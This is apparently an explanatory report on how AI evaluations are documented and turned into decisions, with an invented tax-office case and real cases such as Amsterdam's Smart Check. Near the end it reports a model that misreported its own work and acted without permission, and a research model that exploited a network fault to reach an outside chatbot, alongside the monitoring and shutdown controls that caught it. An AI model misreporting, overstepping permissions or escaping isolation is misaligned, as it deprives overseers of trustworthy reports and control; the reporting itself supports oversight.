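A few large sources can also dominate the count. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98% of all results in its collection don't identify the platform that ran the model. When each of the 31 source formats has equal weight, an average of 73% don't identify it.

The share of results with gaps also depends on what counts as a gap. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so leaving that field blank is not an omission. The project's website now counts a setting as missing only where it applies. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of 134,652 results leave at least one item undisclosed. The figure was 96.5% in June, but both the collection of results and the definition of a gap have changed since then, so the fall doesn't show that reporting has improved.

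Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) provide a check that doesn't depend on this software. They examined 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% omitted the controls on randomness and 61% omitted the records of intermediate steps. The lack of detail is therefore widespread, though its exact extent is unknown.

The comparison between developers and outsiders may partly reflect how each group publishes its results. Developers often use papers and blog posts, so someone has to copy out the scores. Outsiders who use standard testing software can upload its logs, and a converter extracts the settings automatically. Reading the developers' original documents for the 180 pairs could settle the question, but Reuel and colleagues don't report doing so.

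The 51.9% figure may also overstate how often organisations disagree. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software matched only 77.4% correctly. If it merges two benchmarks or models, their scores will appear to conflict. For example, the paper cites scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the scores may well belong to different models. Name errors can also split one benchmark into two, which would make it seem that nobody had repeated a test.

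Some flagged differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same regardless of the number of questions. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points. The 181 groups are also a tiny and probably unusual part of the collection, since people are more likely to repeat tests of popular models or tests that produced suspicious scores.

Reported scores for the same model sometimes differ widely. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, which scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could easily choose the wrong model.

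### Complete records of poor tests

A complete record can describe a bad evaluation. A benchmark with wrong answers in its key could still score 93% for completeness if its creators had explained its purpose and scoring. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as evidence of quality, a practice they call "safetywashing". To discourage this, they give no grades or pass marks.

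The reproducibility signal has a similar weakness. An ordinary result passes if its record gives only the temperature and the output length, without the wording of the prompt. A researcher could not rerun the invented office's test from those two numbers.

Even a much fuller record may not be enough for others to reproduce an evaluation. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. On one benchmark, they followed HELM's procedure but got an entirely different set of questions, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, HELM's official records contained empty answers from the model Pythia, which therefore scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and slightly higher scores. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is what random variation in the answers would produce.

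These problems came to light only because the researchers had the individual answers as well as the averages.

### Five reporting formats compared

Evaluation Cards starts from published scores, so it can't recover details that an evaluator never wrote down. Four other formats help evaluators decide what to write down.

Every Eval Ever provides a standard file for a single test run, which can include individual answers. It accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting scores side by side, which makes it easier to collect old results. The file also requires researchers to specify what a metric means, which matters because the same name can refer to different calculations. For example, Batzner and colleagues give two values of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, for Llama-2-7B. The values are 5.47 and 8.79, although the model's predictions are the same in both cases,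 because one figure averages over tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the other over whole words.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions about an evaluation method, covering who made it, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. The paper's factsheet for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, includes an estimate that 5% of the labels are wrong, which gives a buyer reason not to make much of a one-point lead. But factsheets can contain mistakes. The one for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, describes it both as 80 questions and as a continuously updated arena, apparently through confusion with Chatbot Arena, a related project.

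In Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues recommend that reports cover who the evaluators are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, their conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced models, using a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the organisation chose and paid the evaluators. None of the reports specified what changes would make its findings out of date.

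*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report has to state which threat a test concerns, which scores would be worrying, how experts perform on the test, and what would prove the conclusion wrong. All of this must be in a single document. If a developer leaves out the human score, the report doesn't meet that criterion, even if the score appears in the benchmark's original paper. This is more work for the writer, but it lets readers compare the model's score with the human score without looking for another paper.

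*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied these criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it summarises, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would refute its conclusions. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

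One of their examples shows how much a detail as small as the answer format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, in which the models had to choose one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, the test's creator, required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden o3's improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had some excuse for not discussing the difference.

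The table compares the five formats by what they cover.

| Format | What it documents | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores for language models | Tracing a score and seeing what is missing | Decisions made before the test, and whether a score is good enough |
| Every Eval Ever | One test run | Rerunning a test or studying individual answers | Details that the original source left out |
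| Eval Factsheets | An evaluation method | Deciding whether a test suits a purpose | Results for a particular system |
| Audit Cards | The evaluators, their work and its conditions | Judging independence and access | Technical detail, for which it refers to other guidance |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmark results | Connecting scores to conclusions about risk | Other subjects and kinds of test |

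In Reuel and colleagues' own comparison, only Evaluation Cards covers every category, but they also chose the categories. In practice, the formats work best together. The invented office could use Every Eval Ever's fields for its settings, the Audit Cards checklist for the evaluator's independence, and STREAM's approach to explain which result would have changed its conclusion. It would still have to add the decision and advice for taxpayers, since none of the five formats requires them.

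### When to withhold information

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything. If they release all their test questions, developers may train models on them and spoil the next test. A detailed account of how someone got round a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Test data may contain private information, and a company may want to protect its instructions or software as trade secrets.

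Evaluators can often release only part of the material or share it with fewer people. The AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences: the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the fault. The network also recommends keeping a large part of the questions private to protect a test from leaking. A small private set isn't enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

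Publishing a single example can still help readers a lot. Reed and colleagues discuss a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a series of steps. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of an example and stating whether its difficulty is typical.

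Blacking out names in the invented tax office's letters may not protect taxpayers' privacy, because a letter about an unusual inheritance in a small town could still identify the taxpayer. Instead of publishing the real letters, the office could publish a few fictitious ones that pose the same difficulties, and let approved researchers run the full test on its computers and take away only the scores. Those researchers could then check the result without getting copies of the letters, although the office would have to pay for supervision and decide whom to approve.

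McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give information that has to stay secret to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement about it. A developer that does this loses no credit under STREAM. The public still has to trust that the party was competent and saw everything relevant. A statement that the party had read all 33 questions and found the scoring correct would be useful, but a vague one that somebody "reviewed the methodology" would tell readers little.

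A company can call information a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. An outside evaluator's right to publish offers some protection, but the report should also list every omission, the reason for it, and anyone independent who has seen the missing material. It should distinguish between information that was withheld, information that was never recorded, and settings that don't apply, because all three would appear as empty cells in a spreadsheet.

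### A one-page report for the tax office

This invented report puts the decision first and the advice for taxpayers last, with the details a researcher would need in between.

**Evaluation of the reply-drafting assistant**

**Decision.** On 26 June, the head of the office approved the assistant for simple letters only: changes of address, filing extensions and requests for copies. A clerk must check every draft. Clerks will continue to write all other replies from templates.

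**Results.** The table shows how many replies contained a material error (one affecting what a taxpayer pays, claims or does).

| Letters | With the assistant | 95% interval | Clerks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) | 3.5%–6.1% | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
| Simple | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 1.1%–3.5% | 30 of 600 (5.0%) |
| Other | 34 of 400 (8.5%) | 6.1%–11.6% | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |

The office had preregistered a rule that the whole interval must be below 6%. The result for all letters narrowly failed to meet this rule. The plan had already named simple letters as the group the office might restrict the assistant to.

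**Method.** The evaluator drew 1,000 letters at random from the past year. Twenty clerks checked and corrected the assistant's drafts. Two tax lawyers then marked these replies and a comparable sample of clerks' earlier replies, without knowing which were which. A third lawyer settled disagreements.

The office tested version 2.3 of the vendor's assistant with the office's instructions of 2 May, a temperature of 0.2 and a maximum output of 1,500 tokens. The assistant could search the current tax rules but not past replies.

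**Evaluator.** An outside firm did the evaluation for a fixed fee. None of its staff on the project had worked for the vendor in the past four years. The vendor could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

**Limitations.** The clerks knew about the test and may have checked more carefully than usual. Only 38 letters came from people writing in a second language, too few to tell whether these writers get worse replies. Replies by the same clerk or about the same rule tend to be similar. If the 600 replies to simple letters gave only as much information as 250 independent ones, the interval would extend to 4.6%. That is still below the limit, but the advantage over clerks alone could then be due to chance.

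The letters are withheld because they contain confidential tax details, and the vendor's own instructions to the model are withheld because the vendor treats them as a trade secret. The evaluator saw both. The office's website has the full protocol and three fictitious letters with marked replies. Approved researchers can rerun the test at the office.

These results expire when the office accepts a new version of the model, changes the model's instructions or applies new tax rules to these letters. The office will repeat the test before making any of these changes.

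A note at the top of your reply shows whether the assistant helped to draft it. In our test, about 2 in 100 replies it helped to draft contained a serious error. If something looks wrong, you can call the number on the letter and a clerk will check it again. If a wrong date in our reply makes you miss an appeal deadline, the office will treat your appeal as on time.

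## Turning results into decisions and fixes

Based on the report, clerks at the invented tax office may now use the assistant for simple letters. But the report doesn't show how to fix the assistant for the other letters, where 8.5% of replies contained a material error. Many teams that build products on language models get stuck at this point. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 17 of them described trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

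### What the product teams did

The practitioners were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff at organisations from start-ups with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Most built their products on another company's model, so they could change the instructions, the search function or the interface but not the model. The interviews revealed ten evaluation practices.

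| Kind of work | Practice | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | "Vibe checks": trying the system out and judging by feel | 12 |
| Running evaluations | Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Running evaluations | Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Running evaluations | Automated tests | 13 |
| Designing evaluations | Turning broad aims into specific criteria | 14 |
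| Designing evaluations | Choosing metrics for practical reasons | 14 |
| Designing evaluations | Turning improvised methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Organising evaluations | Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Organising evaluations | Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Organising evaluations | Arguing for time and money | 10 |

Documentation is the least common practice, which makes fixes harder. A team with no record of what it changed last month can't tell why this month's score is better.

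The interviews also revealed five challenges. Earlier studies had found four of them: agreeing on the aims of an evaluation, defining what "good" means, choosing a method, and coping with technical limits and a shortage of people. The fifth and most common is the results-actionability gap. 17 of the practitioners described trouble turning evaluation results into decisions and fixes.

### Why the results led nowhere

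Van der Maden and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that findings are often ambiguous. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her judgement but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation. Feedback from a thumbs-down button is ambiguous too. A practitioner who worked on legal research pointed out that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and the button doesn't show which.

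The second cause is that even when a result is precise, a team may be unable to tell which component caused it. A low score could come from the wording of the instructions, the choice of model, its temperature, the search settings or several of these together. One practitioner described a fault that lay in "the combination of these six things" and required a separate set of tests to find. Another said a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve without knowing what had caused it.

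One practitioner's team chose to measure groundedness, meaning whether the documents a chatbot retrieved support its answers. The product managers understood this measure best, and the group objected to it least. The practitioner asked what the team would do if the score were 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer, and the most anyone offered was to "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product if the score were bad.

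Knowing exactly which component caused the 0.5 would not have solved this problem, because the team had not agreed on how low a score was unacceptable or who would act on it. Another practitioner described a similar failure when findings arrive late in development. Colleagues decide to launch anyway and deal with the faults later, but then nobody ever pays to fix them.

Seventeen of the 19 participants described the problem, but that doesn't show how often results go unused. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and relied on their accounts. Newer tools such as AuditKIT should make some faults easier to trace, but they can't make a company decide what to do about a bad score.

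### Whether informal checks are a stopgap

Van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal "vibe checks" that practitioners often dismissed as unscientific in their own work. They argue that these checks may be a fitting adaptation to language models, whose outputs vary and whose quality is often open to legitimate disagreement. On this view, researchers should help teams make the checks more systematic instead of waiting for metrics to replace them.

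They contrast this with two earlier studies, which they read as treating manual checks as a problem to overcome. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems before the boom that began in 2022, and surveyed 61, of whom 71% trusted manual inspection more than automated methods, yet 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible. Zhou and colleagues described an "in-between phase" in which people used whatever they could find. Their sample was mostly academic, and 77% evaluated mainly to report results in papers, so few of them had a product to fix.

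Nahar and colleagues studied teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort, according to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, and 46.5% of respondents chose metrics ad hoc. Nahar and colleagues treated this as a burden and listed 19 solutions teams were trying, including model judges and custom metrics developed with experts.

All three studies found that people rely heavily on human judgement, but this doesn't settle the disagreement. People may keep checking by hand because nothing else works, or because nobody has yet given them a good alternative. None of the figures shows whether teams that rely on informal checks end up with better products. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their backgrounds, largely in research on how people use technology, influenced their interpretation.

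The first cause they give for the gap is also a reason not to rely on informal checks alone, because teams couldn't act on results like "it feels patronising". In the most convincing examples from the interviews, practitioners used informal checks to decide what to measure. One tried out a model by hand to learn what to look for, then generated many more answers with different instructions and settings for users to rate. Another kept a list of what they liked and disliked in the outputs and turned it into written criteria. For the tax office, a clerk's feeling that a draft is "off" is a good reason to examine it, but the office still needs to count material errors before it approves anything.

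### Three strategies for closing the gap

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three strategies, based on what worked for some of the teams and on related research.

**Teams can plan the evaluation while designing the system.** For each component, they write down its most likely failure, how anyone would notice it, and what they could adjust. One practitioner used a method from safety engineering that starts with a list of things that must not happen, turns them into requirements, and links each test to a requirement, so the team can tell from a failed test which requirement the system has broken.

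**It helps to keep a running record of what failures mean.** Teams log their impressions as ideas to test, meet for half an hour a week to update their criteria, and ask experts whether an output is wrong and why. One practitioner's team reported that keeping these records had saved it weeks.

**The team changes one thing at a time.** For example, it alters only the instructions, measures the effect, and records the change, date, result, and whether it kept the change. Without this discipline, one practitioner's team often threw everything out and started again.

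These are sensible suggestions, but nobody has compared teams that follow them with teams that don't. Changing components one at a time, as the third suggests, may not fix a fault that comes from a combination of them, so the team will have to try some changes together. None of the three requires anyone with authority to promise a response to a bad result.

### Repairing the tax office's assistant

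The invented tax office can apply these strategies to the harder letters. The evaluator draws 500 new ones, clerks answer them with the assistant, and the tax lawyers find material errors in 40 of the replies (8%). The evaluator then reads the full record of each failed reply and notes the first step that went wrong.

| First step that went wrong | Errors | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The search function retrieved the wrong rule | 24 | The vendor |
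| The search function found the right rule, but the model misread it | 11 | The project manager, by changing the instructions, or the vendor |
| The assistant marked a passage for checking, and the clerk sent it unchanged | 5 | The clerks' manager |

Clerks overlooked all 40 errors, but in the last five cases the assistant had flagged the problem, so better search would not help with those.

The evaluator can check this sorting by giving the assistant the correct rule by hand for each of the 24 letters in the first row and asking for a new draft. If the new draft is right, the search function caused the error. If it is still wrong, the model would have misread the rule anyway, and better search alone won't help.

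Suppose most of the 24 errors came from repealed rules still in the search index. The vendor makes one change, excluding repealed rules from the search. The office then runs all 500 letters again. Each new draft goes to a clerk who hasn't seen that letter before, and the lawyers mark the replies without knowing which version produced them.

| | Sound after the change | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
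| **Sound before** | 457 | 3 |
| **Error before** | 15 | 25 |

The change removed 15 errors and added three, leaving 28. To find out whether this could be luck, the office looks only at the 18 letters whose result changed. If the change had made no difference, each of them would have been as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a coin. The chance of three or fewer getting worse is

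(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0038.

The four numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one, two or three of the 18 letters could get worse. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.008, so luck alone would rarely produce such a difference. This is the exact version of McNemar's test.

Using the same letters twice makes the test much more sensitive. If the office had compared 40 errors in one set of 500 letters with 28 in a different set, the *p*-value would have been about 0.13, because one set might have contained harder letters.

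The office has to rerun all 500 letters, even though rerunning only the 40 that failed would take less work. A language model's drafts vary from run to run, so some of the 40 would probably be correct the second time even if nothing had been fixed. Rerunning only those would also miss the three new errors, which are in letters that passed before. All three letters concern earlier tax years, for which a repealed rule still applies, so the vendor's next step is to make the search function look for the rule in force in the relevant year.

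### Why the repair needs fresh letters

The *p*-value of 0.008 shows that the change probably helped with these 500 letters. It doesn't establish how well the assistant will handle next month's letters, because the vendor designed the change after studying the failures in this set.

The vendor may also have tried several changes and reported only the best one. If it tried five useless changes, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is nearly 4%. The office should therefore ask how many changes the vendor tried, and test the reported one on letters that neither the vendor nor the project manager has seen.

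The office also needs fresh letters to decide whether to extend the assistant's use. If the repaired assistant again made 28 errors in 500 replies, its error rate would be 5.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 8.0%. The office's written rule requires the whole interval to be below 6%, so clerks would have to keep answering these letters from templates while the repairs continued, even if the assistant had clearly improved.

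The old 500 letters are still useful because the office can rerun them after every later change to check whether a repaired fault has come back.

### Writing down the response

A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues wanted a plan in which each outcome leads to a definite action. The invented office can write such a plan for the simple letters that clerks now answer with the assistant. Every month, the lawyers mark a random 300 of these replies. The office has converted its 6% limit into error counts, so nobody has to calculate an interval before acting. The whole interval is below 6% if the lawyers find nine errors or fewer, and above 6% if they find 27 or more.

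| Result | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 errors in 300 replies | Continue | Project manager | Next monthly sample |
| 10 to 26 errors | Mark another 300 replies, and return to templates if the combined interval still includes 6% | Head of the office | Two weeks |
| 27 errors or more | Return to templates | Head of the office | Next working day |
| Five or more errors with the same cause | Repair that part, rerun the old letters and test on fresh ones | Vendor for the search function, project manager for the instructions | 30 days |
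| Clerks send three or more marked passages unchanged | Block sending until the clerk has dealt with the mark | IT staff | Two weeks |
| A reply discloses another taxpayer's details | Switch off the assistant and inform the person affected | Head of IT | One hour |

The second row needs the most thought. If the true error rate is 2%, as in the office's test of simple letters, about one month in 12 will produce ten or more errors by chance, so the first response to such a result should be small and easy to reverse. It also needs an end point, or the office would just be monitoring for trends, like the team with the groundedness score.

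The vendor may disagree with a finding. Kalkar and colleagues recommend giving companies a defined opportunity to respond to final findings by correcting the fault or disputing it with reasons. They also recommend that the developer and the deploying organisation each receive the findings about their own part of the system, without the other's confidential information. Here, the vendor would receive the search errors with fictitious versions of the letters, and the clerks' manager would receive the figures on marked passages. If the vendor disputed an error, a lawyer who hadn't marked that reply could decide.

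### When to evaluate again

Besides the changes that the office's report already names, several other events should trigger a new evaluation:

- **A change in use.** The office wants to add a type of letter, send many more replies, or reduce the clerks' checking.
- **A change in the people.** Many new clerks arrive who have never written these replies without the assistant.
- **A warning from daily work.** Clerks suddenly correct far more drafts than usual, or far fewer, which could mean that they have stopped reading them closely.
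- **The passage of time.** A year has gone by without any other trigger.

A vendor may update its model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. The office can also run the same 50 letters every week and compare the drafts. This sample is too small to measure an error rate, but a sudden change in the drafts would be a reason to call the vendor.

AI developers use similar triggers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk. Incident reports can come from staff, users or automated monitoring. The company formally reviews the framework at least every 12 months.

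### How Amsterdam dropped Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a well-documented case of an organisation that tested a system, got bad results and stopped. The city built it to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those they investigated. They also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform human caseworkers.

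The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. An investigator could then ask a flagged applicant for bank statements or visit their home, so a wrong flag could harm the applicant.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for the original model and calculated several measures of fairness.

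| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, a model generally can't treat them equally on all of these measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost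 twice as likely as those with a Western one.

Developers then reweighted the training examples, and most of the bias against applicants with a migration background disappeared. After this apparent success, the city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023.

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. But the model also failed at its main task. The number of investigations went up, and investigators were about as likely to find a real problem as under the old process.

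Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. The model flagged too many people, probably because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias was much harder to explain. Like the product teams, the city had a serious fault that it could not trace to any component.

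This didn't stop Amsterdam from making a decision. It had stated its aims in advance, and the pilot had met neither the aim of reducing investigations nor that of avoiding bias. People have to know why a system fails before they can repair it, but they can withdraw it as soon as they know that it fails at its purpose. An organisation that can't trace a fault should therefore still be able to act, provided stopping is a real option.

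The evaluation had weaknesses. The model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was "better for Amsterdam citizens", which is too vague to be a decision rule. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run its tests on confidential data, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

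Test results were only part of the reason for stopping. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes growing political pressure and sharp criticism from a council of welfare recipients. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the case with Lighthouse Reports, attributes the failure to the pilot's results. Its article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, says the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. The two Lighthouse accounts give different dates, which may refer to separate steps. One says the city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and the other says it shelved the whole project in autumn 2024.

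### How AI companies respond to outsiders

Amsterdam evaluated its own system, but it is harder to find out what happens when outsiders report a fault to a company that hasn't promised to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings from March 2023 to August 2026.

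Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding.

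Governments rarely acted either. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of serious findings that companies ignored, because a study that requires explicit attribution will miss some fixes. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention to older versions, or publish a fix without naming the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues found public reporting on outside audits to be inconsistent, with many companies mentioning evaluators only in general terms.

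Equally, the other 25 findings didn't necessarily change anyone's mind. A company may have planned a safeguard before the outside report arrived and credited the evaluator out of courtesy. The figures measure how often the public can see a link between a finding and a response. That link is rarely visible, so outsiders can't check whether companies act on evaluators' findings.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries. A public register of findings would be a modest start. For each finding, the company would state whether it had fixed the fault, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and give a deadline for any remaining work. It could withhold technical details until a fix was in place.

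### OpenAI's reviews before release

Companies reveal more about how they respond to their own tests. In November 2026, OpenAI described its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

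The safeguards differ by stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so its own behaviour matters more. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) let the company's leaders reject the group's recommendations about safeguards.

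OpenAI also wants to base decisions about training on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. For now, OpenAI's safety cases are best read as a plan for better documentation rather than as proof that a model is safe.

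These procedures matter only if they sometimes lead to an unwelcome decision. They did in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes two areas in which the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The company gave up a commercial advantage by cancelling the release, because the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks.

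OpenAI told the press that the model did not quite meet its bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI sets and applies that bar itself, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the decision was or whether other considerations played a part. Still, OpenAI cancelled a better product a few weeks before launch and named the tests it failed, which is fairly strong evidence that the tests mattered.

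Earlier that month, another result had changed the conditions of a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later in September.

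Monitoring can also prompt a decision. On 20 September, a research model exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Almost all of the delay in September came after detection, so a response table needs deadlines as well as actions.

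### Which decisions the evaluations changed

An evaluation changed a decision if the organisation would have done something else without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but three signs together suggest that the evaluation made the difference: the organisation had an earlier plan, it departed from that plan after seeing the results, and no other reason explains the change equally well. The table applies this test to the cases above.

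| Case | What happened | Effect of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled a planned release after poor results | Changed the decision, by the company's own account |
| Breach of isolation in September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and added safeguards | Changed the decision |
| Smart Check | Amsterdam dropped the system after a failed pilot | Probably changed the decision, along with political pressure |
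| Astra's "Critical" rating | OpenAI had to apply stronger safeguards | Changed the conditions of release |
| Groundedness score | The team collected scores without agreeing on any response | Only accompanied the product |
| Faults found late in development | Colleagues launched the product anyway | Only accompanied the launch |
| The 154 findings without a documented response | Companies may or may not have acted | Unknown |

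This short list can't show how often evaluations change decisions, because cancelled launches are more likely to make the news than ignored test results. In three of the first four cases, though, the organisation had committed in advance to a review, a threshold or stated aims. The people who found the problem in these cases also either worked for the organisation that had to act or had its full cooperation.

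A favourable result also contributes to a launch if the company would have cancelled the product after an unfavourable result. From the outside, such a launch looks the same as one that would have gone ahead regardless.

An organisation can see what difference results make by recording what it would do without them. In the invented tax office, the head would narrowly have favoured adopting the assistant if there had been no test, and clerks would now be using it for every letter, including those where its error rate is 8.5%.

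## Finding out whether an evaluation process works

The head of the invented office recorded what it would have done without a test, and that record shows that one evaluation changed one decision. The same process might not help with another system, or might give a different answer if another evaluator used it. An organisation that plans to use a process repeatedly, or a government that plans to require one, should therefore test the process itself.

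Usability is how easily the intended users can apply a process. Reliability is how closely two evaluators agree when they apply it to the same system. Effectiveness is whether systems or decisions are better because of it. A process can be usable and reliable without being effective. For example, two evaluators at the invented tax office might find a form easy to fill in and give identical answers, while the assistant keeps misstating deadlines because the form has no questions about them.

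### What the makers of tools usually test

Most published tests of responsible-AI tools concern usability, as Berman, Goyal and Madaio found in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024). They searched in late 2022 and found 243 tools, of which 145 were available and concrete enough to study. They chose 27 that differed widely in type, maker and purpose, and read 37 publications about testing them. Only four of the publications dealt directly with effectiveness, and two of those tried to study it, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

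Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. But it is consistent with the larger review in which only 36.3% of tools had any documented test of usability or effectiveness.

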